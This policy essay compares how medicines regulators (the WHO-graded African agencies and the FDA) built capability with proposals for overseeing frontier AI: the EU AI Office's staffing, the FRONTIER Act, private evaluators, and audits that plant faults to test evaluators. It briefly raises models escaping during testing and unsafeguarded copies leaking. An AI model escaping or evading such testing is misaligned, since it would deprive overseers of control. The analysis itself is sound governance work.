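The assessors use more than 260 indicators, according to EMPHNET's *Egypt and Nigeria medicines regulators achieve high maturity level in WHO classification*. They grade each function separately, such as approving medicines, inspecting factories, testing samples in a laboratory, overseeing clinical trials and tracking side effects. An agency with an excellent laboratory but no working system for side effects would have to fix the second before it could get a good overall grade. Sathguru's *Africa’s Regulatory Transformation* gives the four levels:

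| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Some elements of a regulatory system exist |
| 2 | An evolving system performs part of the essential work |
| 3 | The system is stable, works well and fits together |
| 4 | The system is advanced and keeps improving |

By August 2026, ten African countries, fewer than one in five, had reached level 3. Twelve years earlier, WHO's member states had asked it to help countries strengthen their regulators. But the pace has picked up. Tanzania was first in 2018, and Senegal and Rwanda became the seventh and eighth in 2024 (GMP Publishing's *WHO*).

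Some regulators needed much longer than others:

| Country | Regulator or direct forerunner created | Level 3 | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 1993 | 2022 | 29 |
| Ghana | 1997 | 2020 | 23 |
| Tanzania | 2003 | 2018 | 15 |
| Rwanda | 2018 | 2024 | 6 |

These gaps overstate the time the older agencies needed, because WHO introduced the current tool only in the 2010s. Nigeria's regulator may have been good enough for years before anyone graded it. Rwanda's started late, but it could learn from its neighbors, and East African regulators were already reviewing some medicines together. Copying them probably helped, since much of the work of checking a medicine is the same in Rwanda as in Tanzania.

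WHO's grades don't always cover everything a regulator does. South Africa's level 3, for example, is for vaccines. The country's regulator first reached that level in 2022, and WHO confirmed it after a new assessment in August 2026, according to the regulator itself (SAHPRA, 2026). Reassessment is valuable because an agency that had prepared only for the first visit would have had four years to slip back.

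### Does the grading invite box-ticking?

A government that wants a good grade is tempted to improve its written rules more than its practice, like the African finance ministries that scored better on budget laws than on actual budgeting. It can write a procedure for recalling dangerous medicines in a month, but getting pharmacists in remote districts to follow it may take years. Ministers, donors and vaccine manufacturers notice when a country reaches level 3. WHO's *List of National Regulatory Authorities (NRAs) operating at maturity level 3 (ML3)* (2026) is two pages long and reduces hundreds of separate judgments to a single number for each country.

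Readers can also easily take the grade to cover more than the assessors examined. In 2017, WHO found that India's system for regulating vaccines worked well. Five years later, it warned about Indian-made cough syrups that it suspected had killed dozens of children in The Gambia. The vaccine assessment may have been right, but it was not evidence that other parts of Indian regulation could prevent syrups from being contaminated.

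WHO has reduced the risk of box-ticking in two ways. First, foreign experts visit the agency and look for signs that staff follow their written procedures. Second, WHO has changed how it identifies regulators that other countries can rely on. It used to call a regulator "stringent" if it belonged to, or was associated with, an international council that harmonizes drug rules. Health Policy Watch's *WHO Benchmarking Tool Made “More Transparent” In Evaluating Regulatory Authorities* explains that a regulator must now pass an assessment to become a "WHO-listed authority". WHO checks both that candidates have a complete system and how well they perform.

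There is less independent evidence on what level 3 does for patients. *Regulatory Performance of African National Medicines Regulatory Authorities* (Owusu-Asante, Darko and colleagues, 2025) aimed to identify good practices among regulators that had reached level 3. Several of its authors were running those regulators, so they knew the work well but had reasons to see it favorably.

An outsider could test the result directly by buying medicines in ordinary pharmacies and sending them to a laboratory abroad, much as Chong and colleagues tested post offices with letters. If 100 randomly chosen packets all passed, the outsider could say with 95 percent confidence that no more than about 3 percent were bad. Doing this before and after a country reached level 3 would reveal more than another count of procedures. A poor result wouldn't always be the regulator's fault, since smuggling and weak border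 controls can also let bad medicines in.

### Borrowing another regulator's review

Few countries can afford specialists in every type of medicine, so many regulators use another authority's assessment but remain responsible for the decision, a practice called reliance. Under one WHO procedure, WHO shares its confidential reports on a medicine with a national regulator if the manufacturer agrees. The regulator's staff confirm that the company is offering the same product, look for local differences and aim to decide within 90 days.

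Accounting for those local differences can require real expertise. A tablet that keeps for three years in Geneva may break down much sooner in a hot, humid warehouse in Accra. Staff need to know this to ask for stability tests at the right temperature. If they simply copy the foreign approval, their own may be wrong even though the original was right.

Reliance also frees staff for work that no foreign regulator can do, such as inspecting local pharmacies and investigating side effects. It works only if another regulator has done a thorough review and the manufacturer lets that regulator share the results. An AI institute that depends on a larger partner faces similar conditions.

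### How the FDA earned its reputation

In 1937, an American company dissolved an antibiotic in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison. The product killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The law did not require the company to test it for safety. Within a year, Congress required manufacturers to show the FDA evidence of safety before selling a drug.

Frances Kelsey was a graduate student in the Chicago laboratory that helped identify the poison. She joined the FDA in 1960, and one of her first assignments was the sedative thalidomide, already on sale in Europe. She found the evidence of its safety inadequate and kept asking for more. The manufacturer complained to her superiors, but they supported her. Thalidomide turned out to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring proof that a drug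 works as well as that it is safe.

In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that the FDA's influence came from its reputation as much as from its legal powers. Companies, doctors, scientists and members of Congress judged the agency on different things, including its technical skill, results, fairness and willingness to protect patients. A company that thought the FDA's scientists were incompetent might fight a refusal in court or ask a senator to intervene. If everyone trusted those scientists, the company had a better chance of success if it ran the trial they wanted.

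Carpenter also found that during the 1950s FDA pharmacologists were developing ways to judge whether drugs worked, before Congress told them to. The 1962 law therefore gave legal force to some skills and habits the staff already had.

A regulator can have a reputation for expertise without real capability, but outsiders could at least partly check whether the FDA deserved its reputation. Doctors in other countries had used thalidomide, so everyone could see what would probably have happened if Kelsey had approved it quickly. Scientists could also read the trials and argue about the agency's reasoning.

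Caring about reputation can also make a regulator too cautious. If the FDA approves a dangerous drug, the victims can be identified and their families may testify before Congress. If it delays a good drug by a year, the people who die waiting may never know that the drug could have saved them. By the 1980s, patients with AIDS and drug companies were complaining that the agency took too long.

### Fees, speed and dependence

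The FDA was slow to review new drugs partly because it had too few reviewers. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay a fee when they submit a new drug, which the agency spends on reviews. In return, the agency agrees to meet targets, such as finishing a certain share of its reviews by a deadline. The fees paid for about 600 additional staff in the first five years, and the fee for a full application is now more than $4 million.

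Reviews became much faster. The median review took 29 months before the law, according to *PDUFA At-a-Glance* (2026), a summary by BIO, the biotechnology industry's lobby group. ITIF's *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025) reports that average approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002, and attributes roughly two-thirds of that drop, or between six and seven months, to the law. It reports that the average later fell to about ten months.

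Whether safety suffered is harder to establish. *Assessing Impacts of PDUFA on FDA Drug Approval Times* says there was little evidence on whether the agency approved drugs too quickly or too slowly, partly because the benefits and drawbacks of speed are hard to measure. A later study by Frank and colleagues (2014) compared drugs approved before and after the law. Within 16 years of approval, about 27 of every 100 newer drugs had received the FDA's strongest safety warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 21 of every 100 older ones.

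The difference is worrying, but there are possible explanations besides rushed reviews. As reviews got faster, companies launched more drugs in the United States first. In 2024, 68 percent of the new drugs the FDA approved had not won approval anywhere else. American patients are therefore more likely to be the first to experience a rare side effect, which doctors in Europe might once have discovered before the FDA decided. The FDA may also have become better at detecting harm or quicker to issue warnings.

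Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before a review deadline later had more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. FDA officials disputed the data. If the finding is right, the deadlines may have pushed reviewers toward a capability trap.

Faster approval can also save lives. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that patients gained 140,000 to 310,000 life-years because the fee law made good drugs available sooner, and lost at most 56,000 life-years to drugs that companies later withdrew. These estimates depend on many assumptions, but they suggest that a somewhat higher rate of safety problems could be worth accepting.

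Critics also object that the FDA depends on the industry it regulates, since fees now pay for roughly two-thirds of its work on human drugs. BIO replies that a company pays the same whether or not the agency approves its drug. This is an important protection, because reviewers can't earn the FDA money by approving a drug, but it doesn't protect the agency when the whole program comes up for renewal. Congress renews the fees every five years after the FDA has negotiated the targets with industry, and the current program ends in September 2027, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Performance Reports*. Through these negotiations, industry can influence how fast the agency works and what it spends money on without influencing any single decision.

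American Action Forum's *Primer Prescription Drug User Fee Agreement* describes a second protection, a legal trigger meant to keep Congress from replacing public money with fees. Without one, fees could rise for years while the agency's total budget stayed the same and it grew more dependent on the fees.

### What the regulators had in common

All these regulators needed funding they could count on for years. The FDA's five-year fee program lets it hire people for work that will still exist once they are trained, and many African medicines regulators also collect fees. Steady funding can be arranged quickly. Most of the speedup in FDA drug reviews came within five years of the fee law, but the new staff joined an agency that already knew how to review drugs.

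A legal right to information was also important, and how quickly regulators got it depended largely on politics. The United States gave the FDA a right to safety evidence within a year of the 1937 poisonings, while Japan took 13 years to let nuclear inspectors move freely. Such a right has limits. In the Hamaoka case, the authority could have demanded the discarded earthquake simulations, but someone first had to suspect that they existed.

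Visible failures quickly forced most of the legal changes in the United States and Japan. Japan opened its new authority 18 months after the meltdowns, and Congress passed the 1962 drug law within months of learning what thalidomide had done. The African regulators are a partial exception. Their countries had many smaller scandals over fake and poor-quality medicines, but WHO's grades and the hope of making vaccines at home also gave governments a reason to act, even without one large national disaster.

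Regulators took decades to develop experienced specialists and earn a reputation that companies respect. Kelsey could resist thalidomide's manufacturer because she had trained for more than 20 years and worked for the FDA, which had been building up its science since the 1930s. She stayed there until 2005. Japan's authority still relies heavily on people whose careers began long before it existed, and it has perhaps ten years to pass on what they know.

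## Which proposals would build capability in AI oversight, and what could turn them into theater?

Most proposals for AI oversight try to avoid the decades it takes to develop specialists by paying more, borrowing staff, having outsiders do the testing or forcing developers to cooperate. Each could help, but a government could also adopt most of them only on paper.

### More staff and special pay

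By September 2026, eight think tanks and dozens of experts had signed an open letter asking the European Commission to expand its AI enforcement team from 36 people to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The Commission's plans are more modest. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in the two units that handle compliance and advanced models, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. The "additional 38 people" in the Associated Press story were probably these posts.

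The existing staff may be more technical than critics assume. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that most of the 40-odd people in the safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*), though not everyone with such a background can test a frontier model.

Fast growth also means inexperienced staff. Suppose the team grows from 36 to 160 in four equal steps, and 15 percent of the staff leave each year (an invented figure). The office would have to hire about 174 people to gain 124. By 2030, 56 percent of its staff would have been there for two years or less, and the others would have to train them while doing the testing.

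The order of hiring therefore matters. In 2024, the Centre for Future Generations complained in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that the office still had no head of AI safety and no lead scientific adviser more than 100 days after it was set up. People in those posts can judge the next 20 applicants. An office that fills the junior posts first may reach its hiring target without anyone who knows which test to build.

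Special pay would help with recruitment, as it did in Mexico, but a general raise would mostly go to existing staff, as it did in Indonesian schools. The EU would get more for its money from an allowance for scarce technical skills, like the one the British institute offers. The EU also needs to keep its current staff. At least two people left the AI Office for the British institute in 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. If governments outbid one another for the same testers, testers' pay would rise, but their total number would not grow much.

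### A legal right to test before release

The British clause on inspecting AI companies and Australia's planned regulator would both make oversight less dependent on developers' goodwill. Developers have made proposals too. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for governments to have legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments.

The main American bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in a House committee. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, including one that its developer is still building or uses only internally. This would cover models that escape during testing, where EU law has a gap.

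Japan's experience with nuclear inspectors suggests that a right of entry is worth having, but that inspectors won't see records they don't think to ask for. A law could also grant "access" that amounts to little more than a login to a nearly finished product. Useful access would have to include versions without safeguards, the developer's test records and enough time to run tests that take days.

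The law also has to cover the right models. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Officials could raise this threshold by regulation but not lower it. If a developer learned to build an equally dangerous model with a tenth as many operations, the model could fall outside the law, and only Congress could extend the law to cover it. Anthropic's June proposal sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, which would delay this problem but not solve it.

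### Fees on developers

Fees could give an AI regulator steady funding, as they did for American drug reviews. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a new under secretary of commerce who would write the FRONTIER Act's rules and oversee evaluators, but it mentions no budget, staff or fees.

The fees could be small. The bill's top tier covers developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, an average of about $3.3 billion a year. A levy of 0.1 percent of that spending would raise at least $3.3 million a year from each. Five such developers would pay at least about $17 million a year, which is more than Congress now gives the American testing center.

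The risk of dependence would be greater than at the FDA, which collects fees from many companies. An AI regulator with five payers would lose a fifth of its fee income if one merged with a rival. Developers might also ask for deadlines in return, as drug companies did. An office that promised to review every model within 30 days could meet that deadline by making its reviews less thorough. It would be safer to base the fee on a developer's spending, regardless of test results, and to require Congress to maintain its own contribution.

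### Assessors from government research centers

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to have federally funded research centers independently check the NSA's judgments under Executive Order 14409. These centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work under long-term government agreements. The agencies would still make the final decision.

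This is one of the more practical proposals, because the centers already have technical staff, secure buildings and government contracts. Their agreements restrict outside work, so the centers don't depend on developers' money. The federation acknowledges that another reviewer would add time and cost, but considers both manageable.

The centers would be less independent of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so contradicting it would mean contradicting part of the department that chose them. The arrangement would become theater if the centers only reran the NSA's tests and confirmed the scores. To avoid that, they would need to design some tests themselves and report any disagreement to Congress in writing, even if the report stayed classified.

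### Private evaluators, with or without a license

American lawmakers disagree about whether developers should have to hire outside evaluators. According to CSIS, California and New York dropped this requirement before passing their laws, but Illinois kept it. A Massachusetts proposal for evaluations every four months has divided Anthropic from Google and OpenAI (The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*).

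In Congress, the dispute is mostly about licensing. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating, and safety advocates compared it unfavorably with the FRONTIER Act. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describe the main differences:

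| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate the biggest developers | Organizations with a government license | Evaluators that register and certify themselves |
| Can officials set standards for evaluators? | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting an imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who can block a model | The commerce secretary, for up to 90 days at a time | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it |

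Supporters of private evaluation argue that it can keep up with the science better than a statute can. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for not writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, a group that backs the bill, favors competing evaluators who can improve their methods and who would lose their licenses for poor work.

Without licenses, competition could make evaluations worse. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects evaluators to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." New York's experience with its hiring law supports his prediction, since auditors had wide discretion and the city checked little of their work. Anthropic's draft would also let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, but an evaluator who wants to be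 hired again would still have a reason to be lenient.

Anthropic's June proposal had asked governments to set standards for evaluators. The company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted in law, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino also promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws. Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

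Licensing under the FRONTIER Act could also become theater. Before granting a license, the under secretary must find that every element of an applicant's testing plan is adequate. Only someone who could design such a plan could judge it well, so the government would need experts even if it hired private evaluators. An earlier draft gave the job to the existing testing center's director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), but the under secretary would be a new officer who would have to build or borrow the expertise.

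The rule on losing a license could also encourage defensive reports. If a model turns out to be too risky, its evaluator can keep the license by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. An evaluator could protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness in every report. Developers would then have trouble finding the few warnings that mattered.

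Finally, evaluators would have to judge whether a developer's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody can yet measure that risk well, so an evaluator required to answer anyway might check only that the developer had done a calculation, not whether the calculation was credible.

### Borrowing staff from developers

An oversight body could get experienced people quickly by borrowing them from AI companies for a year or two. The danger is regulatory capture, and the EU has already had disputes over industry influence. EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) mentions a complaint to the EU's ombudsman about a conflict of interest at the AI Office.

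Japan's rule that keeps borrowed nuclear staff away from their own employer's cases would work less well in AI, where a handful of companies compete closely. An engineer on loan from OpenAI who couldn't review OpenAI's models would review Anthropic's or Google's instead, and learn a rival's secrets.

It would be safer for an oversight body to have engineers on loan from the industry build tests on open models and train permanent staff. These engineers should disclose any shares they own and have no say in decisions about particular companies. The body could publish how many of its test designers were on loan. If that number never fell, the body would be relying on the industry's expertise without developing its own.

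People can also move in the other direction. Anthropic has given METR access and is in early talks with several organizations, including Hugging Face, about independent evaluation. Public testers could similarly spend months inside a company. They would learn how its records work, but they should rotate before they start to think like its employees.

### Testing the overseers

Outside auditors could plant faults in the work of both public testers and private evaluators. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress's audit office, the GAO, would already report to Congress each year on the market for private evaluators and their independence from industry. An evaluator can be independent and still miss most dangers, so the report would be much more useful if it included detection rates.

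Even a small trial could reveal a large difference between two evaluators. Suppose auditors plant 12 faults for each to find, and one finds nine while the other finds three. If both were equally skilled, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time. Publishing such results would give evaluators a reason to compete on finding dangers as well as on price.

The audit office would need engineers to create realistic faults, and the government research centers could supply those engineers. The engineers could start with open models, which they could alter without a developer's permission. The trials would lose their value if the same center both created the faults and worked as an evaluator, or if a minister could decide which results to publish.

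### The case against larger public bodies

The money needed is small compared with what developers spend, but qualified people are scarce. An expert who joins a government testing team might otherwise have made models safer at a developer. If the new team mostly reads documents, the public could end up less safe. This is a good reason to measure what recruits find before hiring many more.

Delay can also lead to deaths or financial losses. A model that finds software flaws is useful to hospitals and power companies as well as to attackers, so holding it back for a month keeps it from all of them. A short review during which a few trusted defenders can already use the model would reduce this harm. This is part of what Executive Order 14409 tries to do.

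Adding testers also adds places from which a model could leak. A government copy without safeguards would be an attractive target for foreign spies. Testers can avoid some of this risk by working on the developer's computers, although the developer may then be able to see what they are testing.

Political misuse is a serious objection because in June 2026 the US government forced two Anthropic models off the market without publishing a standard. Anthropic's draft would make a similar order much harder by requiring a court to agree. However, according to Hashim, the court would have to consider the harm of blocking the model but not the harm of leaving it available. The FRONTIER Act takes a middle course. The secretary could act quickly, but would have to give written reasons, justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one, and report it to Congress. The first order would expire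 after 45 days.

Some critics would rather let private evaluators do the testing, or make developers pay for the harm they cause. Private groups can pay more and hire faster, and METR has produced better public analysis of some risks than any government has. But no company has to give METR access, and governments know things about weapons that private groups don't.

Developers know the most about their models, and liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, gives them a reason to use that knowledge even if no official asks the right question. According to Uuk, some members of the European Parliament have proposed adding liability rules to the AI Act.

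Liability works poorly for the largest accidents, because a company can't pay more than it has. A developer worth €50 billion that caused €500 billion in damage could cover at most a tenth of it, so it would have too little reason to prevent the accident. The payment would also come too late for anyone killed. Liability could still handle ordinary harms, letting public testers concentrate on catastrophes.

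### Powers first or capability first?

The FRONTIER Act would give the new under secretary 180 days from its passage to write minimum requirements for developers' safety plans, rules for licensing evaluators and criteria for deciding when a change to a model matters. Six months later, large developers would have to hire auditors and publish plans that meet the requirements. Giving a new office this much work so soon would be premature load bearing. The office would start with no staff, so it would probably copy much of this material from developers' existing policies, and the copied rules could last for years.

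To avoid this, an oversight body should have five things before a law requires it to judge every new model:

1. a technical leader and several people who have designed tests before
2. funding for at least a few years
3. a secure place to run dangerous tests, so that its own experiments don't attack anyone
4. tests that have found planted faults in open models
5. a staffed channel for incident reports, and a named official who can act on them

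Most of these proposals require no new power over developers. A body could carry out the first four with open models and public money, so imposing the duty before this preparation is done is hard to justify.

The opposing case is that powers must come first because access depends on them. Testers can't learn to examine unreleased frontier models by practicing only on open ones, whose hacking skills are months behind. Good researchers may also refuse to join a body that developers can shut out, as happened to the British institute for 17 days. And politicians tend to pass strong laws soon after a visible failure, so if a government spends three years preparing, Parliament may have lost interest.

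Formal powers can be useful before an office has the staff to use them often, and the EU provides some support for this view. The Future of Life Institute reports that the AI Office will keep relying mainly on technical discussions with developers and use its formal powers when those discussions aren't enough. A developer is more likely to answer an informal question fully if the office could later compel an answer.

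The two sides conflict less if a law separates what an oversight body may do from what it must do. Parliament could immediately let testers demand a model, see the developer's records and receive incident reports. It could postpone the duty to assess every model until the testers had passed a trial in which they had to find planted faults. In the meantime, they would thoroughly examine one or two models of their choice each year.

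This approach could also become theater if the body never used its new powers and kept announcing that it wasn't ready. The law should therefore require it to publish how often it had used each power, and set a final date for it to take on the full duty. If the testers still failed the trial by then, licensed evaluators could take over the routine assessments while the public body kept its powers and a smaller task. Postponing the date would be easier for everyone involved, and one postponement would probably make the next one easier.
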